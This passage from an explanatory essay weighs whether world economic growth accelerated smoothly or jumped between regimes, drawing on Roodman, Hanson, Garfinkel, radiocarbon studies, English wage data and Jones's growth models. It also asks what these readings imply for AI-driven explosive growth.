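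The results also depend on what the curve measures. For population alone, Roodman finds almost the same B as for output, 0.56, but a median date of 2175. The date is later because his fitted curve implies growth of only about 1.2 percent a year at the 2019 population, and the shortcut formula then puts infinity nearly 150 years away. The fit for income per person gives 2028, but it deserves little trust because it also implies that a typical history would have exploded before 6600 BCE.

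### Where history left the curve

A model can match the data it was fitted to and still predict poorly, so Roodman also fitted the model only to data before a given date and simulated what might come next. One such test measured how unusual the size of the world economy in 1820 was, given the data up to 1700.

It was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes, so only one simulation in twenty produced a larger economy. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included the growth of the preceding decades. After 1960, output was instead lower than the model implied.

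Roodman finds long runs of high results and long runs of low ones, which would come in random order if the equation were right. A formal test confirms that the runs are unlikely to be chance. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. A jump to a new growth rate would produce such a run of high values, and some researchers think that the whole record consists of a few jumps.

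The low values since 1960 may be only a pause. Roodman observes that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and in his data output grew more slowly between 1 and 1000 CE than in the five thousand years before. But on a curve that ties growth to the size of the economy, a slowdown should be judged by how much the economy grew during it. World output rose by only about half in that millennium, but almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. With B at 0.55, the increase since 1960 should have more than tripled the growth rate. Instead, growth rose in the 1960s and then fell back, and AI Impacts also finds that the acceleration has reversed over the past half-century.

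Roodman's curve captures the broad direction of the record, from almost no growth to several percent a year. It fits less well over the past two centuries, the period with the best data, when growth was first faster than the curve predicts and then slower.

### What an infinite forecast means

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that a singularity in an equation signals a coming change of regime. As the date of the singularity approaches, a factor that could safely be left out of the equation becomes important.

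The equation treats innovation as a continuous stream of tiny improvements that reach the whole world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and this delay alone would prevent infinite output, although output could still become enormous. Energy may also limit growth, because production needs it and the sun and the earth's interior supply it at a limited rate. The equation also assumes that people invest a fixed share of output, but they would surely change their behaviour in an economy that was doubling every few months.

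Roodman simulated an economy with four inputs: technology, capital, population and skills. Output feeds back into all four, and all four decay over time. He ran the simulation twice, starting technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 units in one run and at 0.03107, a third of one percent less, in the other. In the first run, the economy stagnated for a long time and then grew explosively around 1800. In the second, decay outpaced investment and the economy never took off.

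Roodman then added natural resources to the model, which renew themselves slowly and are used up by production. With these resources, the explosion came about a thousand years earlier. But as output shot up, it exhausted the resources, and the economy collapsed to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people might switch to cleaner energy or conserve what they have. Still, the result shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinite output.

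He takes the infinity as a sign of instability. He thinks AI is the most plausible source of continued acceleration, but that environmental damage or a catastrophe could instead make output fall sharply. He argues that standard models such as Solow's produce steady growth only because economists assume it. His own model assumes that more output still leads to more people. That has not been true of the richer countries since about 1880, so the instability he finds may describe the past economy better than today's.

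## Or did growth jump from one rate to another?

Growth was faster than Roodman's curve implies in the nineteenth century, and slower after 1960. A jump to a faster, steady rate would produce this pattern. Historians have long divided the past into ages of foraging, farming and industry. If the growth rate was roughly constant within each age, then it jumped twice rather than rising steadily.

### Hanson's growth modes

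The economist Robin Hanson turned this division into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) and revised it in 2000. He treats world output as the sum of several economies, each growing exponentially at its own rate. A new economy starts too small to notice, but it grows faster than the old one and eventually determines the overall growth rate.

Suppose an old economy of 100 units doubles every 900 years, while a new one of 0.1 units doubles every 15 years.

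| Year | Old economy | New economy | Growth of the total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.08% |
| 75 | 106 | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| 150 | 112 | 102 | 2.3% |
| 225 | 119 | 3,277 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 126 | 104,858 | 4.7% |

Neither economy's growth rate ever rises, but the growth rate of their total rises more than fiftyfold in 225 years and then levels off. Anyone who measured the total only during the changeover would see continuous acceleration.

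With a plain sum like this one, Hanson needed four modes to match the record, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year mode corresponds to no obvious historical era and seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore prefers a version with three modes and a more flexible way of combining them:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy and y the new one. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near 0 makes it more gradual. Hanson's best fit puts a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He finds the difference plausible because foragers and farmers competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

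| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 246 times | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | 144 times | over 590-fold by 2000 |

The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola Hanson could find. But the foraging growth rate depends almost entirely on the figure for 10,000 BCE and two earlier population estimates, ten thousand people around 2,000,000 BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The oldest estimate comes from genetic evidence, which is a poor guide to how many people were alive. If one tribe wiped out another and took its land, genetic diversity could shrink while the population grew.

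The industrial rate is doubtful for a different reason. It implies that world output doubles every 6.3 years, but output has never grown that fast. Hanson explains this by a slow transition, with the new mode overtaking the old one in 2020. By his formula, growth at that point should be half the new mode's rate, or between 5 and 6 percent a year, but growth in 2019 was about 3 percent.

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth about as much as an earlier one did. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. He also uses the step from the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, to the growth of foraging societies, and gets 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

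The four-mode version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent, but the same reasoning gives doubling times between about three weeks and four years. The forecast of doublings within weeks therefore depends on which of the two models is used.

The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry multiplied output by as much as foraging or farming did before the next mode replaced it, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other ways of counting give dates as late as 2162. When he fitted his preferred model only to data up to 1900, the estimated midpoint of the industrial transition moved from 2020 to 2060, while the doubling time hardly changed. He concludes that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates. In the abstract of the final version, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

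### A single transition

Garfinkel also thinks that growth probably changed abruptly around the industrial revolution, but he doesn't expect jumps to follow a regular pattern. In his view, something that had held growth back disappeared, or a new feedback loop began. Such a change might not happen again.

He takes one possible story from the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade created a boom in England, especially in textiles, and raised wages. Expensive workers and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. Growth began with trade but could then continue through invention, and it later spread to other countries.

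Limited energy may have been one of the obstacles. Before people used fossil fuels on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. They could also use wind and water, but only where they found them. Institutions can also hold growth back, whatever the size of the population. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history.

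Garfinkel finds Hanson's account the neatest alternative to a single accelerating curve, but not the most likely one. He suspects that growth within the earlier eras was irregular and that each era had a rough upper limit on how fast its economy could grow.

### How much can the ancient figures show?

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other well-known series offer little independent support. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Kremer took most of his estimates from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and Maddison drew heavily on it for all dates before 1500. Hanson and Roodman also use the atlas, directly or through others, so the similar growth they find before 1500 largely reflects McEvedy and Jones's guesses.

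The apparent acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on the population estimate for 1 CE. In Roodman's figures, the population rose 2.6-fold between 1 and 1500 CE, from 168 million to 438 million. At that rate, it would have grown nearly 600-fold in the 10,000 years before 1 CE. It grew only 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up.

Now suppose that 250 million people were alive in 1 CE, about one and a half times the estimate. Growth after that date would be slower, and at that slower rate the population would have grown only about 42-fold over the previous 10,000 years. But reaching 250 million would have required more than 60-fold growth over those years, so the acceleration would disappear. Christiano, who defends the accelerating curve, accepts that the estimate for 1 CE could easily be wrong by more than this.

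Garfinkel also estimated the scale exponent from the old population figures without the industrial era. When he added the data points one at a time from 10,000 BCE onward, the estimate did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, it was significantly above 0 for most of the record, but mainly because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

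Garfinkel's 95 percent range for B is roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for data up to 1700. That excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes both exponential growth (B = 0) and considerable acceleration (B = 0.4). The result is better evidence of poor data than of constant growth. Garfinkel gives it little weight because he considers many of the figures close to armchair guesses.

### Evidence from radiocarbon

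Archaeologists can estimate population changes without the atlas by using radiocarbon dating. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other remains, so researchers count the dated remains from each period, correct for the greater loss of older material, and treat the result as a measure of relative population.

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado to estimate population growth. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by an average of 0.041 percent a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate. Both populations rose and fell much faster over shorter periods.

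These results fit poorly with an accelerating curve. At 0.041 percent a year, a population grows about 18-fold in 7,000 years. With B at 0.55, its growth rate should have risen almost fivefold, but the researchers found a roughly constant long-term rate. The comparison is inexact because the model ties growth to everyone who exchanges ideas, and that group may have extended beyond Wyoming and Colorado.

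The results don't fit Hanson's model well either. These forager populations grew more than 100 times as fast as his foraging mode and about half as fast as his farming mode. Growth must have been slower at some earlier time, since projecting 0.04 percent a year backwards would imply that only a few people were alive 50,000 years ago. But if Zahid and colleagues are right, farming did not cause the speedup. They suggest that the global climate or human biology regulated growth.

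Other researchers do find that population growth surged after farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reports evidence of this from both radiocarbon dates and cemeteries, where the proportion of young skeletons indicates how many children people had. But skeletons are better evidence of births than of deaths, and Zahid and colleagues argue that deaths could have risen almost as much as births. They calculate that an increase from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would have doubled the growth rate if death rates had stayed the same.

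A surge does not always mean a lasting change in the growth rate. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, which uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean, describes a rise from 8,100 years ago to a peak around 7,500 years ago, followed by a decline of about a thousand years.

In the most extensive comparison, *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) looked for one major shift in each of eight regions. The shifts they found ranged from about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East to 2,300 years ago in Australia. Each expansion came in several waves. Within the expansions, growth tended to speed up as the population increased, much as it did during the industrial revolution, and then slow again.

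This result gives some support to both readings. A feedback loop may have operated within each expansion, even though the expansions were separate. Because they happened at different times, the world total could rise smoothly while individual regions jumped. But the test could detect at most one break per region, so it couldn't show whether a region had several.

How far to trust the method is a further question. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) collected published estimates, including these:

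| Population | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Past 5,000 years | 0.04% |
| South America | 14,000 to 6,000 years ago | 0 to 0.13% |
| Kuril Islands | 2,500 to 2,000 years ago | 0.2% |
| Big Horn Basin, Wyoming | Five growth periods | 0.16 to 0.31% |
| Agta, Philippines | 1950 to 1965 | 1.4% |
| Ache, Paraguay | 1930 to 1970 | 2% |

The first four rows come from radiocarbon dates and the last two from population counts or estimates of living groups. To see whether the method could explain the gap, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that repeatedly boomed and crashed over 50 to 100 years, then generated the radiocarbon dates it would have left. The dates reflected changes in the average population but not the booms and crashes.

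This limitation matters less for the long-run question, since the accelerating curve concerns averages over thousands of years. Their other argument is a bigger problem for the curve. They think the long-run average population of foragers depended on how much food the environment could supply, so a warmer climate could have raised it without any improvement in technology. Christiano also worries that people who change their way of life may leave different amounts of datable material. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that radiocarbon is almost useless for choosing between the two readings.

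### England before and after 1600

England has much better records, with wages and population estimates going back to 1250. High wages are not proof of high productivity, however, because they also rise when workers are scarce. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two causes. Their simplest equation is:

log of wages = constant + log of productivity − 0.7 × log of population

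If the population halves while productivity stays the same, wages rise by about 62 percent. The figure of 0.7 comes from the Black Death, which killed much of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. The researchers compared wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law tried to hold wages down.

Repeated plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If the English had become more productive in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population rose together, which implies higher productivity under the equation. Productivity growth most likely began around 1600.

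| Period | Productivity growth per decade, simple equation | Preferred estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | 0% |
| 1600 to 1800 | 4% | 2% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 19% | 5% |

The preferred estimate allows for investment in capital and, after 1760, for land becoming less important. Coal's share of the energy used in England and Wales rose from about 11 percent in 1560 to 92 percent in 1850. Coal let the economy expand without a matching increase in forests for firewood and fields for fodder. Bouscasse and colleagues count this as a change in the structure of the economy, not as productivity growth. The size of the jump around 1810 therefore depends partly on what counts as productivity, but the change itself fits Garfinkel's view that the old sources of energy had held growth back.

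Three and a half centuries without measurable progress, followed by sustained growth, look more like a jump than a smooth curve. I would not claim more than that, because Bouscasse and colleagues allowed the average growth rate to change only twice and fixed one of the dates at 1810, so a gradual acceleration would also have appeared as steps. They also cannot distinguish zero growth from very slow growth. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is well within the margin of error of Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates.

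England also had only 1 to 2 percent of the world's people before the Black Death. The population theory applies to all people whose inventions eventually reach one another. England could have stagnated while other places advanced, or grown by adopting what they had learned. So even if England's growth rate clearly jumped, the world's might not have.

A region that starts to grow hasn't necessarily entered a new growth mode either. The researchers find that England's population took more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. Because population responded slowly, modest productivity growth could keep wages high for centuries before extra people brought them down. This may explain golden ages such as those of Song China and Holland, which did not lead to an industrial revolution.

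### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

Christiano objects that a model with several jumps has an unfair advantage, because more adjustable numbers allow a closer fit to almost any data, including random fluctuations. Hanson's preferred version has eight, consisting of a starting size and growth rate for each of three modes, plus two values of a. An accelerating curve needs only about three. When Christiano fitted curves to simulated economies that accelerated continuously but irregularly, he found that two spliced exponentials often looked convincing.

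He also points out that growth accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. In Kremer's figures, population growth rose from 0.23 percent a year in the late seventeenth century to 0.45 percent in the late eighteenth, 0.82 percent in the late nineteenth and 2 percent in the 1960s. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries could produce the same pattern, as the example of the old and new economies also shows. The transfer of American crops to other continents may have added a one-time boost early in this period. Acceleration after 1500 therefore doesn't favour either side much.

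Garfinkel's case for a jump relies more on the differences between industrial and farming societies in energy sources, transport, education, institutions and research. Christiano answers that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely unless they all changed together, because the combined effect of changes at different times would be gradual. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, perhaps because some triggered others, but admits that existing explanations don't fully explain what happened.

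Roodman also objects that Garfinkel often tests the wrong claim. Garfinkel concentrates on whether B equals 1, but growth accelerates at any value above 0. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His estimate for the period before 1700 counts against Kremer's curve but does not rule out a slower acceleration.

Roodman also finds the growth-mode model hard to interpret as a theory. Taken literally, it means that every later economy existed from the start but was at first too small to measure. If the industrial economy had doubled every 15 years since antiquity, its output in 1 CE would have been worth far less than a grain of wheat. Hanson suggests that a new mode may instead become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, but he doesn't give an equation for this. Still, Roodman considers it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because his own model failed to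 predict nineteenth-century growth.

### What would another jump look like?

Hanson's reading leads to a forecast at least as dramatic as Roodman's. Even a comparatively slow new growth mode, with output doubling every two years, would make the economy a million times larger in forty years. Garfinkel's reading doesn't lead to a specific forecast, and one commenter on his essay suggests that growth will eventually fade because the supply of transformative inventions is finite. But Garfinkel concedes that if growth has jumped twice before, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50 percent, though he doesn't say when it would happen.

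The timing of the next jump depends on whether jumps become more likely with each passing year or with each doubling of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 2 percent per century. Roodman's series contains between 15 and 16 doublings over that period, and growth of 3 percent a year would add about four more in the next century. Counting by doublings therefore gives a chance of roughly 40 percent for that century. If farming did not cause a jump, as the radiocarbon evidence from Wyoming and Colorado suggests, the two estimates fall to about 1 percent and 24 percent. All of these estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only one or two past jumps.

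Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* that describing past growth as a series of growth modes, rather than an accelerating curve, would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth, because economic models in which machines replace human workers would still predict it. Christiano similarly treats history as little more than a reason not to assume that the future will resemble the recent past, and relies on current technology for the rest of his case.

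Roodman's curve implies that growth should already be about 7 percent a year, so each further year at 3 percent is evidence against it. If growth instead jumps from one rate to another, it could stay steady until shortly before the jump. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode starts to matter in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent, for example from 3 to 3.2 percent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

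Christiano describes a slower start for AI, in which an automated sector doubles every year or two. That sector would add about 5 percentage points to growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. Even then, anyone watching national growth statistics would have only a few years' warning.

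## Why has growth in the richest countries held steady?

Growth in the richest countries has not sped up for well over a century. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts the average since the late nineteenth century at 2 percent. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold in 150 years.

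According to the third premise of the historical argument, growth settled at a steady rate because extra output stopped producing extra people, and so stopped adding to the supply of labour. It is easy to confirm that extra output stopped producing extra people. It is much harder to show that this kept growth steady, because much else changed over the same period.

### Extra output without extra people

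As the demographic transition spread, the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from almost five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. In his data, world output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, while population grew only two and a half times. In a Malthusian economy, population would have grown as fast as output, reaching about 27 billion, and average income would have stayed at its 1960 level.

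Machines partly replaced the missing workers but not the missing inventors. The Slate Star Codex post *1960*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives the example of tractors, which let one farmer do the work of many but can't invent anything. Once growing economies were adding tractors faster than people, more output no longer led to a matching increase in the number of people having ideas.

The timing fits only roughly. Births in the richer countries began to fall around 1880, but world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. If everyone on earth contributed equally to invention, economic growth in the richest countries should have continued to accelerate until then. Alexander answers that most inventions came from a few advanced countries, whose population growth slowed earlier.

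But Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If the number of people determines how fast ideas arrive, income growth should have slowed as well.

### What steady growth requires

The economist Charles Jones has an explanation that covers both the end of the acceleration and the steadiness that followed. Economists call it the semi-endogenous growth model. It uses the same equation for ideas as the Malthusian model, with research effort (R) in place of population:

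growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

As before, A is technology, λ reflects the effect of extra researchers and φ that of past discoveries. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R / (1 − φ)

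Jones (2021) finds in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that American data fit a φ of about −2 if λ is 1. The formula then divides the growth of research effort by 3, so 3 percent annual growth in effort raises technology by 1 percent a year. After 70 years, technology has doubled, and a further 1 percent improvement takes eight times as much research as it did at the start. Research effort has also grown about eightfold, so progress continues at the same pace.

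Growth also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology improved by 2 percent a year for a while, research would get harder faster than research effort grew, and progress would slow. Jones calculates that with φ at −2, growth would fall halfway back to 1 percent in 14 years.

Growth in a Malthusian economy did not settle at a steady rate, because faster progress also made research effort grow faster. This held as long as ideas did not get harder to find too quickly. Once the number of researchers stopped depending on output in this way, the same equation produced steady growth. The model therefore supports the third premise, and it also predicts that growth will slow if research effort grows more slowly.

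The table applies the formula to growth in the number of researchers, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Researchers counted | Their growth per year | Long-run growth in technology |
|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 1981 to 2003 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| OECD countries, 2003 to 2018 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| United States, 2003 to 2018 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| OECD, China and Russia, 2003 to 2018 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
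| Growing in line with world population today | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Constant number | 0% | 0% |

Jones isn't sure how to count China's researchers, because many may have been catching up with existing technology instead of extending it. If these researchers count fully, research effort has hardly slowed.

A different calculation gives similar results. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, compared past growth in ideas of 1.61 percent a year with growth in research effort of 4.2 percent, which implies a ratio of 0.38 instead of one third. With that ratio, research growth of 2.8 percent would produce growth of 1.1 percent. But the calculation assumes that the economy had already reached its steady rate, so it can't be evidence that the economy had done so.

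### How much harder has research become?

The value of φ comes largely from Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They calculate an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then calculate research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by that number. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed level or fallen. Each researcher therefore adds at most about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as one did in the 1930s.

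Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year.

Chips are nevertheless an unusually favourable technology. Their density rose roughly three-million-fold while the effort needed to sustain its growth rose 18-fold, so each doubling made the next only slightly harder. Crops are at the other extreme. American crop yields grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew between six- and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Jones's estimates of 1 − φ show how much the difference matters. With λ at 1, the formula gives these growth rates for a research effort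 that rises by 7 percent a year:

| Technology | 1 − φ | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 35% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 2.3% |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 1.0 to 1.2% |

Critics have objected to measuring progress in percentages. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of corn, whose yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while American agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Researchers' productivity therefore held roughly steady when measured in bushels, but the annual percentage gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent as yields rose from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre.

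The disagreement is partly about what "harder to find" means. If φ is 0, constant research effort produces constant absolute gains in technology. Ideas could then be described as no harder to find, but the formula still requires research effort to grow by 1 percent a year for technology to grow at the same rate.

Patent data pose a more serious challenge. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patenting of American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research input had risen, and that firms whose patents grew faster still tended to have faster productivity growth. They also found that the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain had declined.

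Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes an earlier version of the study. In that version, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by half since 1977, although the data varied too much to be sure it had increased. Breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. These are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. The article attributes the slowdown to markets, because less productive firms have been taking market share from more productive ones.

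Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms' reasons for patenting can change. The two findings could also both be true. Firms may find as many ideas per dollar as before while each idea raises productivity by a smaller percentage, and growth depends on that percentage. If weak competition is responsible for the lost growth, better policy could recover some of it, and φ may be less negative than Bloom and colleagues' data suggest. Adding researchers, human or machine, would also achieve less if good inventions failed to spread.

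### Gains that cannot be repeated

American income growth held up while population growth fell because other sources of growth took its place. Jones divides the 2 percent annual growth in income per person since the 1950s into five parts:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
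| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| A larger population | 0.3 |

Capital doesn't appear because it grew about as fast as output. Americans averaged about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century. Each extra year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by about 5 to 7 percent, so an extra year per decade adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. The share of the population in work rose from around 55 to 62 percent, mainly because more women took jobs. The figure for talent reflects falling discrimination, which let more women and Black Americans enter occupations that had excluded them.

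Only the last source in the table, population growth, can continue indefinitely. People cannot spend more than their whole lives at school, and the share of people working in research cannot exceed 100 percent. Schooling has already levelled off among Americans born in recent decades. Better schooling makes each researcher more productive, but the gain stops once schooling stops increasing. If the first four sources ran out and the population grew by 1 percent a year, Jones's model implies that income growth would eventually fall from 2 percent to 0.3 percent.

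This breakdown is approximate. Jones attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas, but he can't observe how much of it came from a larger population and how much from a larger share of people doing research. He calculates the split by assuming that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises technology by a third of a percent. He also suspects that official figures miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. His estimate of how much growth came from better use of talent is uncertain too, since another study found that American factories had come to use their resources less efficiently.

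The slowdown may also be far off. When Jones wrote, fewer than 10 million people worldwide, about one in a thousand, worked as full-time researchers or the equivalent. He can imagine that number rising three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. That would eventually make incomes 1.4 to 1.9 times as high as they would otherwise be, and might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Removing the barriers they face could add as much as another 0.3 points to annual growth in the United States, according to research that Jones cites.

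These figures qualify the premise that labour limited growth. The world always had many more people who could have done research, but extra output no longer automatically led to extra researchers, as it once had through population growth. Governments and firms still paid for more of them, so research effort grew several times as fast as the population.

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) finds that if populations shrink in the same model, living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. Women need to have slightly more than two children on average to keep a population from falling in the long run. In the late 2010s, the average was 1.7 in high-income countries, 1.8 in the United States and 1.3 in Italy.

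Suppose technology is improving by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers begins to fall by 1 percent a year. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, technology never rises more than 59 percent above its starting level. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, it would rise less than threefold, because fewer and fewer people would be looking for them. If the population keeps growing, technology improves without limit. Jones remarks that the difference between 2.2 and 1.9 children, which is unremarkable for a family, determines whether the economy grows forever or stagnates.

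### The fastest growth with human workers

Countries behind the frontier have grown much faster than 2 percent a year. Japan's output grew by more than 9 percent a year from the mid-1950s to 1973. South Korea and Taiwan grew by about 8 or 9 percent a year from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s, and China by almost 10 percent in the three decades after its reforms of 1978. No other large economies have grown so fast for so long, so these are the best test of how much growth abundant labour can produce.

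Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) examined the sources of growth in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and about 1990. Young measured how much the workforce, its schooling and the capital stock had increased, and attributed the growth they didn't explain to total factor productivity (TFP). In South Korea, output outside farming grew by about 10.3 percent a year, but TFP grew by only 1.7 percent. TFP growth ranged from 0.2 percent a year in Singapore to 2.3 percent in Hong Kong, and several ordinary economies in Europe and Latin America had done as well.

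Paul Krugman brought these findings to a wide audience in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), which compared Singapore's growth with that of the Soviet Union. Between 1966 and 1990, the share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27 to 51 percent, and investment rose from 11 to more than 40 percent of output. Singapore could not repeat either increase, because the same proportional rises would put 96 percent of the population to work and push investment above total output.

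Later research revised some of these figures. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, estimated TFP from wages and the returns on capital instead of from quantities. If Singapore had grown only by adding machines, the return on each additional machine should have fallen, but returns stayed about constant. His estimate of TFP growth was more than 2 percentage points higher than the usual one for Singapore, 1 point higher for Taiwan, and about the same for South Korea and Hong Kong.

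China seems to have relied more on productivity. Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins (2008), in *Accounting for Growth*, attributed about 3.6 percentage points of its 9.3 percent annual growth between 1978 and 2004 to total factor productivity. However, official statistics may overstate China's growth. Young calculated in *Gold into Base Metals* (2003) that firms' understatement of inflation added 2.5 percentage points a year to measured growth outside farming.

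All these economies eventually slowed. Japan's growth fell to about 4 percent after 1973 and to around 1 percent after 1990, and China's has fallen to about 5 percent. Workers had moved from farms to factories, most young people were already in school, and the gap between local and foreign technology had narrowed. Extra machines also add less output when there are few extra workers to use them, as we would expect from the third premise. But the supply of new workers and the supply of techniques to copy shrank at the same time, so we can't tell from the slowdown how much each mattered.

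A sceptic about explosive growth can instead argue that a shortage of cheap labour is not the only thing that limits growth. China had hundreds of millions of poorly paid farm workers and could copy the world's technology, yet its growth averaged about 10 percent a year, not 30.

Growth has held steady partly because it depends on how fast the workforce increases, and even a large workforce can grow slowly. Employment in China grew by only about 2 percent a year in Bosworth and Collins's data. People who left farming produced more in factories, but they could make that move only once. A machine workforce that doubled every year would increase the supply of labor much faster.

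Capital also limits growth. Suppose an economy's buildings and equipment are worth 2.5 times its annual output and 5 percent of them wear out each year. If it invests 40 percent of output, as the fastest-growing Asian economies did, its capital grows by 11 percent a year. For capital to grow by 30 percent a year, the economy would have to invest 87.5 percent of output. If capital were worth only one year's output, investing 35 percent would be enough.

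The Asian record therefore suggests that abundant labour would not be enough for growth of 30 percent, though it doesn't rule out growth above 10 percent. Growth of 30 percent would also require equipment that produced far more for its cost than Asian factories did, or people willing to invest nearly everything they produced.

### Other explanations of steady growth

Roodman doubts that steady growth has a simple cause. In his models, growth speeds up or dies away unless the parameters balance exactly. Standard models produce steady growth only if some input grows at a constant rate. Like Jones, Roodman considers population the most plausible such input, since people reproduce in proportion to their number. But American income growth held steady while population growth fell, so he finds it hard to rule out that the past two centuries are a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start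 of a long slowdown.

In Jones's accounting, more schooling, more research and better use of talent kept growth steady, but only if they happened to rise by enough, decade after decade, to offset slower population growth. Asterisk says it would be an incredible coincidence if wars, policies and education booms had cancelled out. The coincidence is smaller than it looks because growth has not been perfectly steady; American productivity growth, for instance, has weakened since the early 2000s. Still, a theory that depends on several temporary forces adding up to 2 percent for so long leaves room for other explanations.

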